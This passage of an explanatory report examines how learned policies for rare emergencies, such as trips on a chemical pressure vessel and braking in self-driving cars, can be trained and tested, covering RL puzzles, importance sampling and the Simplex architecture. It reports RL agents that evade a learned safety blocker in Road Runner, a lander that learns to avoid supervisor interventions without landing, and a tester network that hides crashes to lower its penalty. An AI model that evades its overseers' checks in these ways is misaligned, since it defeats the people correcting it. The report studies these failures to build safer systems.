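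The models were then trained with RL to get out within a limited number of steps. After two failures, they chose the hammer 77 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent before training. After one failure, when switching is still premature, they chose it 10 per cent of the time, down from 22 per cent. For the vessel, this corresponds to fewer missed trips and fewer false trips.

To make the right action rare, the researchers replaced most of the scripted games with games by a late player, who switches only after four failures, when it is too late to win. This let them vary how often a timely switch appeared in the training data, from 1 in 23 decisions after two failures down to 1 in 23,000. The emergency stayed fairly common, since 5 per cent of locks still changed, whereas in a real plant both the emergency and the response are rare.

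### Why a group without a success teaches nothing

The researchers used a popular RL method called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same problem several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one attempt in four wins, the average is 0.25, so the winner has an advantage of +0.75 and each loser has −0.25. The update then makes the winning moves more likely. If all four attempts lose, or all four win, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

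Only the hammer works on a changed lock, so the model learns nothing from a group of attempts in which the hammer is never used in time. Meanwhile, it keeps being rewarded for using the key on normal locks. When the models had seen the timely switch to the hammer in at most 1 in 232 decisions, they did not learn it in any of 90 training runs. RL even reduced the small probability they initially gave the hammer by a quarter to a half.

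When the switch was less rare, most runs learned it either for all nine tested pairings of obstacle and tool or for none. Of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during RL, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

This suggests that practice on some emergencies can teach the program a response to others where it has never tried that response. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suspect that all the pairings depend on one shared mechanism inside the model, though they have not looked for it. Their obstacles are identical in structure and differ only in name. Tripping a plant is also the same action in every emergency, but a blocked outlet and a failing stirrer may look quite different in the readings.

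### Counting successful groups

Before RL starts, the researchers can calculate the chance q that a single attempt at a given problem uses the alternative tool in time and wins. A group of N attempts then contains at least one such success with probability

1 − (1 − q)^N.

Summing this over every group in a run gives the expected number of successful groups. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch rose from one in ten with about 10 expected successful groups to one in two with about 35 and nine in ten with about 80.

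The number of attempts is a worse predictor of whether a run learns the switch. Each run had 102,400 attempts, divided into either four attempts at each of 25,600 problems or 256 attempts at each of 400 problems. With the switch at its most frequent, nine of ten runs learned it from 25,600 problems, but only one of ten learned it from 400. Fewer runs learned it from 400 problems because those include only about 20 changed locks, so a run can have at most about 20 successful groups, however many attempts it makes at each lock. Showing the same 400 problems eight times led all ten runs to learn the switch. Repetition worked well here because changed locks, unlike plant emergencies, are much alike.

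The count also shows that models can still learn a rare action with more training. At 1 in 232, every run had failed on the original training budget. When the researchers tried four and eight times that budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, close to the 15.1 their formula had predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the formula predicts an even chance of success at about 40 times the original budget.

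As an illustration, suppose a policy for the vessel trips in one simulated demand out of 1,000, with 16 attempts per group. Each group then has a 1.6 per cent chance of containing a success, so reaching 35 successful groups would take about 2,200 demands. A simulator could supply that many, but the real vessel would take 22,000 years to do so.

The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and training recipe. A lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller, raised the requirement two- to threefold. The largest model had 85 million parameters (adjustable numbers), tiny by current standards, and the games used a vocabulary of 108 words and symbols. A formula fitted to some model sizes did not predict results for sizes outside that range. The researchers also tried OLMo-3-7B, a public language model with 7 billion parameters, but could not run the RL experiment on it because it won only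 60 per cent of ordinary games, mostly because its replies were not valid moves. The paper is a preprint, and nobody has yet shown that the count works in a realistic control task.

### Making rare events common and correcting for it

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) studied a related problem in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. They considered disasters that strike regardless of what the program does, such as a broken cable in a telecommunications network. They made the disaster far more frequent in a simulator than in reality and corrected the results by importance sampling, which weights each simulated step by its true probability divided by its simulated one. If a disaster has a true chance of 0.001 per step and the simulator raises it to 0.5, each disaster counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a step and each ordinary step as 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The weighted average is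 still correct and stabilizes in far fewer steps.

They tried this on a simulated network linking ten North American cities, in which each link failed about once in four years. Their algorithm adjusted the simulated failure rate as it ran, settling at one failure per link every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's long-term value converged quickly. The standard method, temporal-difference learning, reached the same value, but slowly and with more noise.

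The method estimates how well a fixed plan performs but does not itself find a better one. It also requires knowing the true rate of the disaster. If engineers assume one demand every ten years and the true rate is one a year, their estimate of the harm from demands will be a tenth of the true figure. In a chemical plant, the operators' own actions can cause an overpressure, which violates the assumption that disasters occur regardless of the actions taken.

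Temporal-difference learning may need less data than these results suggest. It updates its estimate for one state from its estimate for the next, so it can combine separate pieces of experience. For example, it could learn from some records how often raised pressure becomes very high, and from others how often very high pressure ends in rupture. It would not need a record of the whole sequence, but it would still need records of the last stage before the rupture. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (2024) gives mathematical support for predicting rare events from records much shorter than the time it usually takes for one to occur.

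### A person who blocks dangerous actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, asked whether a program could learn by trial and error without causing a single disaster. In their scheme, a person watches the program, blocks each catastrophic action before it takes effect and substitutes a safe one, while the program receives a penalty. The person's decisions then serve as labelled examples for a second network, the blocker, which takes over the watching. (The blocker is in effect a shield that has learned its rule from examples.)

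They tested the scheme on three Atari video games, with a person watching for the first four and a half hours. They chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, as a timely trip avoids a rupture. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe. Without oversight, the learning program caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the blocker, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

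The scheme failed in Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. A player who dies there at the right moment repeats part of the level and can score more points than by moving on, so the program had an incentive to die. An early version of the blocker prevented the usual way of dying, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for its pursuer. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the blocker's 20,000 training frames and trained it again. Deaths fell to one in 10,000 frames, compared with one in 200 without oversight.

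A program rewarded for keeping a plant in production would have a similar incentive to find readings that a learned blocker does not react to. The blocker therefore has to handle inputs that the other program has, in effect, selected because the blocker gets them wrong.

The other obstacle is the human time needed for labelling. Saunders and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the time per label, the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to see. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. A more careful learner gives its supervisor fewer examples to collect. Once the Pong program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it approached the zone only once in about 100,000 observations, and starting from a program that good would have taken 110 days of labelling. At the vessel's ratio of about five million ordinary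 seconds to each informative one, the same formula gives 16 years.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods that learn from human takeovers still generally rely on the operator to monitor the machine and decide when to step in. The paper proposes giving that job to a second learning program and keeping the person as a backup.

A program can also learn to avoid interventions without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander that a supervisor stops whenever it descends too fast near the ground. Trained with an existing method, the lander learned to stay away from the ground altogether. Pronovost and colleagues got it to touch down by also keeping the new policy close to an earlier one that already reflected some knowledge of the task. A trip policy trained only to avoid interventions might likewise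 shut the plant down at every small rise in pressure, because operators have little reason to intervene in a plant that has already stopped.

### Forgetting disasters that no longer happen

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than anything the program could gain, but the program never completely stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, they took a program that had mastered Pong under the blocker and counted how often it still tried to enter the forbidden zone. The table gives attempts per game.

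| How the program chooses its moves | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, following the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness did not help while the program was still learning, but turning off the learning did. The researchers attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it trains on new experience. Once a program plays well, it stops encountering the disaster, so its updates come from uneventful play and gradually erase what it learned about avoiding the disaster. In the Pong program, the probability of a catastrophic move drifted between one in a billion and three in ten.

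Lipton, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, proposed a separate memory for disasters. Their program stores the last few states before each disaster in one collection and states from safe play in another, and trains a "fear model" to tell them apart. When the program estimates the value of an action, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the fear model's output for the state that follows. Because the disasters have their own collection, long periods of safe play cannot crowd them out of the fear model's training. But the collection starts empty, so the method offers no protection against the first disaster.

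The simplest precaution for a trip system that may wait ten years between demands is to stop its learning before installation. If the policy kept learning while the plant ran normally, it could lose its emergency response, and nobody would notice until the next demand.

### Adding rewards to imitation in hard driving scenes

Road traffic produces many near misses, so it is easier to learn about danger there than in a chemical plant. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) used over 100,000 miles of driving that the self-driving car company Waymo had recorded in San Francisco. They trained a classifier on 5,600 ten-second scenes that people had labelled as leading to a collision or near miss and 80,000 labelled as safe. The classifier then ranked millions of other scenes by difficulty.

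The study compared four ways of training a driving policy in simulation. Behaviour cloning copied the recorded driver's action at each moment. Closed-loop imitation also copied the driver, but the policy drove in the simulator during training and so learned from the results of its own mistakes. The RL method used no recordings of drivers and penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The combined method used both imitation and this penalty. The table shows the results after training on the hardest tenth of scenes. A failure is a collision or a departure from the road.

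| Method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined method cut failures by 38 per cent compared with the better imitation method. Over all scenes, it did no better than that method and covered less distance. The lost distance means that some of the policy's safety came from excess caution, comparable to false trips in a plant.

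Penalising approaches within a metre also led to fewer failures than penalising only collisions and departures. Penalising such approaches resembles penalising high pressure on the vessel.

The other road users in the simulation repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car. The researchers classified 40 failures of the combined method. In 15 of them, another road user ran into the car because the car was no longer where it had been in the recording. Real drivers might have braked. The failure rates therefore compare training methods in one simulator and do not estimate accident rates on the road.

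### Broad pretraining in place of failure examples

All of these programs had to learn about danger from experience with the task itself. Recent driving models start from networks that other researchers have trained on large collections of images, text or video, a process called pretraining. These collections include pedestrians and parked cars in many contexts, so the network might already have some of the background knowledge that a new driver brings to the first lesson.

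Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested this hope on six models that turn camera images into a planned path for the next few seconds. Four build on models of images and language, and two on models that generate video. In 4,273 real driving scenes, the researchers drew a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into the vehicle's path, half a second to two seconds ahead. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow. Each model planned a path for the original scene and for the edited one, and the researchers checked both plans for collisions with the inserted object. The plan for the original scene is the baseline because it shows what would happen if the model ignored the hazard.

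Many of these emergencies were not especially demanding. A car travelling at 30 km/h with an obstacle two seconds ahead has 16.7 metres to spare. To stop one metre short it must brake at

8.33² / (2 × 15.7) = 2.2 m/s²,

about a quarter of what a car can manage on a dry road.

Four of the six models hardly reacted to a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, increasing their share of safe plans by only 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points over the baseline. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 had the best result, improving by 35.7 points on scenes similar to its training data, but 62 per cent of its plans were still unsafe.

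Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor also write out their reasoning before they plan. Pretraining had helped them recognise the inserted pedestrians as hazards but had not taught them to avoid collisions reliably. The models mentioned most of these pedestrians and wrote that the car should slow down or stop, but the path they planned usually led to a collision. Even when the researchers inserted an explicit instruction to stop immediately, both models collided in most scenes.

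Further training on ordinary driving seems to have made the problem worse. ReCogDrive's developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. At low speeds, its improvement over the baseline for stationary cars fell from 10.4 points after the first stage to 4.9 after imitation of human drivers and 3.3 after RL. Over the same stages, its score on a standard test of ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8. The first two copies also differ in the component that produces the path, so training may not explain the whole decline. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a test of what driving models forget when developers adapt them. The test uses 1,000 unusual scenes, selected for elements that few scene descriptions mention.

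Theodoridis and colleagues next asked whether RL could teach ReCogDrive to brake. They let it make 32 attempts at each of 300 dangerous scenes. In only about four of the scenes (1.3 per cent), the attempts included a safe plan that RL would have reinforced. This was the same obstacle as in the key-and-hammer puzzle, but in a realistic driving model.

They worked around this by calculating the right path for each dangerous scene themselves. They used the braking formula to produce a path that stopped one metre short of the object, or braked as hard as possible if there was no room to stop. They trained the model on 11,742 such examples, mixed with equal numbers of ordinary scenes and scenes with an object drawn safely to one side. The last group kept the model from learning to brake for anything that looked drawn in. After only 276 updates, the improvement over the baseline rose from 0.5 to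 41.4 points, averaged over all objects and distances. For animals, which the new examples did not include, it rose from 0.1 to 28.1 points.

Retraining raised the share of safe plans from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent on unedited images of real stationary vehicles, when the model was given a speed high enough to hit them. Braking alone could not have avoided these vehicles with half a second's warning, so the figure understates what the model had learned. The score for ordinary driving fell by only 0.2 points. In scenes without an inserted object, the retrained model shortened its planned distance by a fifth or more 0.9 per cent of the time, which suggests few false alarms.

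This is the best evidence here for training. The model learned an emergency response without examples of real crashes, and the response carried over to objects missing from the new examples. But engineers had to know in advance which emergency to teach and what the right response was. That was easy for an obstacle in the road but would be harder for a runaway reaction nobody had foreseen. A plant's forty readings are also less likely than a pedestrian to resemble anything in a general collection of images and text.

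The test may exaggerate the failures because it scores a single plan, while a real car replans continually and might brake a moment later. *Fail2Drive*, a simulated driving benchmark with rare situations such as animals crossing and fully blocked roads, lets the car keep reacting. On its unfamiliar scenarios, the language-based driving model in *BLUE* (2026) succeeded 59.0 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for the model it extends. A planner that involved no learning succeeded 95.3 per cent of the time, but it received information about its surroundings directly from the simulator and did not have to interpret camera images. Its score shows that a car can handle nearly all of these situations if it has that information.

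### From a successful experiment to a reliable system

The puzzle and the retrained driving model both show that a network can learn a response it almost never gave at first. Before installing such a network, an owner needs to know how often that particular network will fail to respond correctly. Results for the training method are not enough to establish this, because runs with the same settings can end in opposite ways. When nine runs out of ten learn to use the hammer, the tenth produces a network that is useless on a changed lock, and only testing the finished network can show which kind it is.

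The scenes in the driving benchmark are not representative of real demands, because the researchers chose the objects and distances to provoke a reaction and did not try to match how often each hazard occurs on the road. If the 3,228 scenes in its larger collection were representative and independent, and a model avoided a standing pedestrian in every one, the result would rule out a miss rate above about 0.0009 with 95 per cent confidence, which is within the numerical range of SIL 3.

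For most of the first 16 million frames of Road Runner, the early blocker kept the death rate very low, and an inspector who tested it then would probably have approved it. The rate later climbed almost to the level without oversight, even though the game's rules stayed the same, because the learning program had changed its behaviour and taken the blocker into situations it had not met before. A policy that engineers freeze before testing can face the same problem, because the operators, other machines and other drivers it has to deal with can still change their behaviour.

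## Simulated failures as training and test data

The strongest argument for using simulated failures to train AI for emergency decisions is that engineers cannot stage these failures in a working plant. In simulation, they can rupture a pressure vessel a thousand times in a day without hurting anyone.

A simulator can also show whether a tripped vessel would have held, which no plant record does. Engineers can save the state at the moment of the trip, run it once with the trip and once without, and compare the outcomes. Repeating the run without the trip under different random disturbances gives the chance of rupture from that state, which is used in the break-even rule. The real vessel would take 500 years to visit one state 6,000 times, but a hundred processors would finish that many simulated runs in ten hours, at ten minutes a run.

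Simulated ruptures can help the real plant only if they have the same causes as real ones. To estimate the risk, engineers also need to know how often each cause occurs.

### Making a rare rupture common

Suppose engineers want the chance that the vessel ruptures during one production batch, and the true figure is one in a million. In ordinary simulation, they let faults and disturbances occur at their natural rates and count the ruptures. If p is the chance of rupture and n is the number of runs, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

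√((1 − p) / (n × p)).

An error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million runs, which would include only about 100 ruptures.

Importance sampling, the method Frank and colleagues used for their telecommunications network, needs far fewer runs to reach the same precision. Suppose the vessel can rupture only if the cooling pump fails, which happens in 2 in 1,000 batches, and the relief valve sticks, which happens in 1 in 1,000. If the faults are independent, they coincide in two batches per million, and the vessel ruptures in half of those, depending on how full it is.

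The engineers now impose both faults in every run, so about half the runs end in a rupture. They give each rupture a weight equal to the natural probability of the imposed faults divided by their simulated probability:

(0.002 × 0.001) / 1 = 0.000002.

If 50 of 100 runs end in a rupture, the estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or one in a million. The number of ruptures typically varies by about 5 either side of 50, so the error is again 10 per cent, with a millionth as many runs.

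The engineers needed to know in advance how often pumps and valves fail, but not how often ruptures occur. As in the telecommunications example, a wrong failure rate makes the estimate wrong in proportion, and the calculated error of 10 per cent does not account for this. Wrongly assuming that the two faults are independent can cause a larger error. If a hard frost disables both parts in one batch out of 10,000, the faults coincide about 50 times as often as the engineers assumed.

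### A route to failure that the test never samples

Now suppose that a blocked outlet also ruptures the vessel once in a million batches, even with the pump and valve working. The true risk is then two in a million. The simulator never blocks the outlet, so the estimate stays at one in a million with an apparent error of 10 per cent. Increasing the test to 10,000 runs would reduce the apparent error to 1 per cent but still leave the estimate at half the true risk.

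Importance sampling gives the right average in theory as long as every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the simulation, but that chance can be so small that some failures almost never appear. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a quantity that follows the standard bell curve and causes a failure if it is far enough from zero in either direction.

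Suppose a failure is any value at least four standard deviations from zero, which has a chance of about 1 in 32,000 on each side. If testers centre their samples on +4, about half the samples are failures on that side. A sample at −4 or below would turn up once in about 1.6 quadrillion runs, with a weight of at least 26 billion. These weights make the average correct in theory, but no real test would ever include such a sample.

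Arief and colleagues found the same problem in standard methods that search for failures automatically. They built an example with two routes to failure and tried the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves its sampling towards the worst runs so far. A simple version found only one route and underestimated the risk by about 50 per cent, although its calculated error was below 5 per cent in all but the most extreme setting. Another method, adaptive multilevel splitting, which copies the runs that come closest to failure, underestimated the risk by 30 to 40 per cent. The cross-entropy method worked well with two sampling centres, but a tester would have to suspect a second route to choose two.

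An error of a factor of two is small compared with a safety integrity level, which covers a factor of ten, but the error can be much larger. If the missed route is 100 times as likely as the known one, the estimate is about 1 per cent of the true risk.

### An upper bound from an incomplete search

Arief and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on the risk. Their method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation, assumes that if a run fails, every run that is at least as extreme in all respects also fails. They call this orthogonal monotonicity.

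For the vessel, the two variables might be excess inflow and lost cooling. Suppose a run with 20 per cent excess inflow and 40 per cent lost cooling ends safely. Under the assumption, every run with no more of either is also safe. On a graph of the two variables, each safe run therefore marks a rectangle of safe conditions. The engineers count everything outside the rectangles as a failure, including conditions they have never simulated. Apart from sampling error, an incomplete search can then make the estimate too high but not too low.

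Many overlapping rectangles have a jagged edge, and importance sampling would need a separate centre for each corner. To get a smoother boundary, the method trains a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the rectangles. An optimisation program finds the most likely failure points along the boundary, and importance sampling centred on those points gives the upper bound. If the network is poor, the bound is looser but still valid.

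The researchers tested this on a simulated car following another for 60 seconds. The car in front changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, so 15 random numbers described each run. In one setting, the method needed 5,644 sampling centres with the rectangles alone and 42 with the network's boundary. Ordinary simulation, also given 10,000 runs, never produced a crash.

The following car used a fixed formula, whereas a learned policy could easily violate the monotonicity assumption, for instance by responding correctly when the car in front brakes hard but missing a gradual slowdown. After a safe run with hard braking, the method would then mark as safe a rectangle that contains a crash, and the upper bound could be too low. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee without monotonicity. The bound also covers only the variables in the simulation, which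 were 15 accelerations, so it leaves out events such as a ladder falling off a lorry.

### Training traffic to test a car

Real traffic involves far more than 15 random numbers, and importance sampling gets less efficient as more of them change. The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose the weight of each altered step averages 1 with a variance of 0.1. After 100 altered steps, the average squared weight, which largely determines how many runs the test needs, is 1.1^100, or about 14,000. With only five altered steps, it is about 1.6. Feng, Yan and colleagues therefore kept most simulated traffic natural and changed only occasional manoeuvres in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021).

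In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used RL to train a network to decide when to make these changes. The network controls the vehicles around the car under test.

Their method trains the network only on critical states. A state is uncritical if no available manoeuvre would change the expected outcome, for example because the nearest vehicle is far away. In practice, the researchers identified critical states using a deliberately high estimate of the car's chance of crashing within about a second. Training skips the uncritical states and joins the critical ones, so the reward for a crash takes fewer steps to reach the decisions that led to it.

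In the first experiment, the network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and earned 20 points whenever the tested car crashed. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The dense method discarded 99.3 per cent of the steps, including every step of 80.5 per cent of the episodes, and learned to cause crashes. Ordinary RL used the same algorithm on all the data and made no progress. This result is stronger evidence for the curse of rarity than the theorem is, because it does not depend on the theorem's assumptions.

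The researchers then used dense RL to measure crash rates. All vehicles drove naturally, except that at selected moments one might make a dangerous manoeuvre, with a probability set by the network. Importance sampling weighted each crash. The table shows how many runs it took to measure the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
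| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the 400-metre highway, trained traffic caused a crash in about one run in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million for natural traffic. Crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent, but the speed-up was only about a tenth of that because, unlike in the vessel example, the weights varied from crash to crash.

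To check their estimates, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million runs in natural traffic. At the measured crash rate, those runs would include only about 37 crashes, divided among four types. The comparison could have revealed a large error in the overall rate, but it provides little evidence about the rarer types.

For the track tests, the researchers surrounded a real Lincoln with virtual vehicles. The car ran Autoware, an open-source driving program. The researchers sent it the virtual vehicles' positions by radio and could also draw them into its camera images. This method tests the real car's software, steering and brakes without endangering anyone. To keep the number of laps manageable, the researchers used a simplified traffic model on the tracks, so the larger speed-ups from these tests are not comparable with those from the simulations. They also had to calculate how many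 runs natural traffic would need, because 25 million runs were too many to drive.

A trained tester can also miss a route to failure. The training reward penalises crashes with large weights because they make the estimate less precise. If the network gathers its own training runs, it can reduce the penalty by avoiding those crashes, which then disappear from the estimate. When the researchers tried this, the network caused more and more crashes, but the estimated crash rate was too low. They solved the problem by gathering training runs with a fixed rule that triggered a dangerous manoeuvre 1 per cent of the time. But the rule used the criticality measure to choose the vehicle and the manoeuvre, so a type of crash that the measure doesn't detect could stay almost as rare in the test as in natural traffic.

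### Predicting which moments are critical

For cars, engineers can estimate criticality with a formula based on distances and speeds. Where no such formula exists, they might learn to estimate criticality from data. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, define criticality as the probability of a safety-critical event within a given time from the current state. They train a model in three stages to predict it.

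1. A network learns to score critical examples higher than ordinary ones, and the researchers discard the examples with low scores.
2. A classifier trains on what remains. One half of it sees equal numbers of critical and ordinary examples, and the other half sees them in their actual proportions.
3. Dense RL adjusts the classifier's final layers using only episodes that ended in a failure.

Bai and colleagues tested the model on two standard simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft on the moon and walking on two legs over obstacles. Ordinary examples outnumbered critical ones in the training data by 12,600 to one for the lander and 15,600 to one for the walker. The finished model correctly identified 99.2 per cent of critical examples and 99.1 per cent of ordinary ones for the lander, and 93.1 and 91.7 per cent respectively for the walker.

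If the test data were as imbalanced as the training data, the lander's detector would raise about 120 false alarms for every correct one, and the walker's about 1,400. At the lander's false-alarm rate, a detector that checked the vessel every second would raise about 296,000 false alarms a year, so it could not be used as a trip. It could still help engineers decide what to simulate, because it would discard 99 per cent of ordinary moments and keep nearly all the critical ones.

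The filter discards 0.8 per cent of the critical examples, and the harm depends on which ones. Losing examples scattered at random among familiar emergencies matters little, but if they all belong to one type of failure, such as the blocked outlet, the filter removes that type from both training and testing.

### Using simulated crashes to train the car

Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic and left training the car itself to later work. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), a university news article, describes how researchers trained a car's driving software on simulated near misses as well as crashes. The article reports a 90 per cent improvement in safety performance at Mcity, the university's test track.

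Henry Liu, who worked on both projects, says developers often face a "seesaw problem". When they train the software on variations of a fault they have found, another side of the same problem appears, or a new one. Liu and Feng had already argued that training needs near misses as well as crashes, and Liu adds that near misses occur a thousand times as often in simulated tests. The key-and-hammer puzzle supports this argument, because the model learned nothing from groups without a success.

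If "90 per cent" means a tenth as many crashes in representative emergencies, the improvement equals one safety integrity level. But the article gives no crash rates before or after training, so it does not show how safe the car became.

A policy also needs training on more than simulated emergencies. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) observes that three training methods, which use recorded driving, gradually harder scenes and deliberately hostile traffic, differ mainly in which scenarios they sample. It proposes optimising the choice of scenarios as part of training. For the vessel, the sample has to include ordinary operation and harmless disturbances as well as ruptures, and the model's probabilities need the same correction as after oversampling.

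### The simulation gap

Feng and colleagues call their crash estimates unbiased, meaning that trained traffic gives the same average result as natural traffic in the simulator. They argue that this natural traffic represents real roads because they based it on large collections of recorded driving. The accuracy of the estimates therefore depends on how well the recordings, and the models built from them, represent real behaviour, especially in emergencies.

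The standard driver models in SUMO, the traffic simulator they adapted, are designed not to crash, so the researchers replaced them with models based on recordings of real drivers. They mainly simulated road layout and moving vehicles, which are two of the six layers in a common scheme for describing driving scenes. The other layers include weather and temporary changes to the road, which the test mostly left out, so a car that fails in heavy rain could pass it.

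In their preprint on the curse of rarity, Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelling other drivers create a gap between simulation and reality. The manoeuvres that matter can have probabilities around one in a million, so a small absolute error may be large compared with the true rate. Overestimating the rate leads to excessive caution, and underestimating it leads to unexpected failures. If the recordings contain only ten examples of a manoeuvre, chance alone makes the estimated rate uncertain by about a third. Importance sampling carries that error into its weights, and running more simulations does not reduce it.

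Searching for worse emergencies can widen the gap between simulation and reality. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) points out that rare-event simulations often use simplified models of chance, which can make them less realistic. Its method searches directly for dangerous vehicle paths and penalises those that depart too far from normal traffic. A weak penalty allows manoeuvres that no driver would make, while a strong one may rule out real but unusual emergencies.

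Generated driving worlds, in which a neural network produces the traffic or the camera images, have an additional problem. The network might generate a convincing scene of a child running out between parked cars, but engineers cannot calculate the scene's weight without knowing how often it would naturally occur. They can still use the scene to train a car or expose a fault, but not to estimate a PFD.

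Chemical plants and power grids are easier to simulate than human behaviour because much of what they do follows known physics. A simulator can calculate a vessel's pressure from equations for mass and heat, but it has no equation for when a driver will look at a phone. The physical equations still depend on quantities that change or that nobody has measured well. Deposits on a cooling coil reduce the heat it removes, and a valve may open more slowly after years of corrosion. On a power grid, a controller might disconnect some customers to prevent the voltage from collapsing. Whether it disconnects enough depends partly on how thousands of electric motors behave as the voltage falls. The grid's operator knows this less precisely than the properties of its own lines.

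Engineers can vary these quantities from run to run so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions. This reduces the harm from an inaccurate estimate if the true value lies within the range they chose, but it cannot correct an equation that omits an important effect.

Engineers can measure the gap for false trips by running the simulator-trained policy on old recordings from the real plant. For missed trips, they have to rely on milder events, starting the simulator from the conditions before a recorded disturbance and comparing the predicted pressures with the measured ones. A good match is evidence that the simulator gets the early part of an emergency right, but the record ends when the plant recovers or the operators trip it. Engineers can't check the simulation of the minutes before a rupture, when metal yields and liquid boils violently, unless they have laboratory tests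 or accident records to compare it with.

Near misses allow a similar check for road traffic. Feng and colleagues compared near misses in trained simulated traffic with those in natural simulated traffic, using measures such as the time left before a collision and the distance between bumpers. The two sets matched within the precision of the test. Comparing simulated near misses with ones recorded on real roads would measure the simulation gap.

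### Failures that nobody modelled

Valves rarely stick, but engineers know roughly how often it happens and what effects it has, so they can simulate it as often as they like. A policy trained on these simulations may learn the right response without data from a real stuck valve.

Simulation can also reveal dangerous combinations that nobody thought of. In one unscripted crash that Feng and colleagues' network found, a vehicle cut in front of the tested car while another moved in behind it from the left and a third accelerated on its right, leaving no way out. In another, a vehicle cut in and forced the tested car to brake. That opened a space for a second vehicle, which changed lanes 2.8 seconds later and caused the crash. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes a traffic simulator built on the same approach, claims that such searches uncover "unknown unsafe events" specific to each car.

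These events were unknown only because nobody had predicted the combination. The simulator already contained the vehicles, lanes and manoeuvres. If a reactor model has no variable for the stirrer's blades, no search of that model will find a failure in which the stirrer loses them. That failure has zero probability in the simulation, so importance sampling has no samples of it to weight, and the upper bound of Arief and colleagues does not cover it either.

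Engineers could estimate how common such omissions are by collecting emergencies from similar plants and checking whether the simulator can reproduce each one. If it reproduced all of 299 representative emergencies, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it omits less than 1 per cent of emergencies. The emergencies would have to be new to the simulator's designers, because a simulator built to reproduce known accidents would pass a test on those accidents. Even if the simulator reproduced all 299, the policy's PFD could be nearly 0.01 if it missed every emergency that the simulator omits.

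A trained policy might still respond correctly to some faults missing from the simulator. If the stirrer loses its blades, the temperature rises, and a policy that has learned to trip on rising temperatures could respond correctly without any training on stirrer faults. But engineers cannot test this in a simulator that does not include the fault. A pressure switch is easier to trust with such faults because it trips when the pressure crosses the set point, whatever caused the rise.

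## Safety rules enforced while the system runs

A rule as simple as the pressure switch's can also protect a plant run by a learned policy. Engineers specify what must never happen, such as the pressure exceeding 12 bar, and add a separate component that can overrule the policy to prevent it. The policy then does not need to have learned the emergency response, so the shortage of failure examples matters much less. The protection depends instead on whether the rule is right, whether the component has accurate information about the plant's state, and whether a safe action is available.

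### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* described such an arrangement, called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, writes that it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, based on Sha's own, show three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple one that engineers can trust, and logic that checks for danger and switches between them.

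For example, a program can sort a list with a fast new routine, then run a short check that the result has the same items in the right order. If the check fails, the program sorts the list again with a slow routine that has been proved correct, so the answer is always right but sometimes takes longer.

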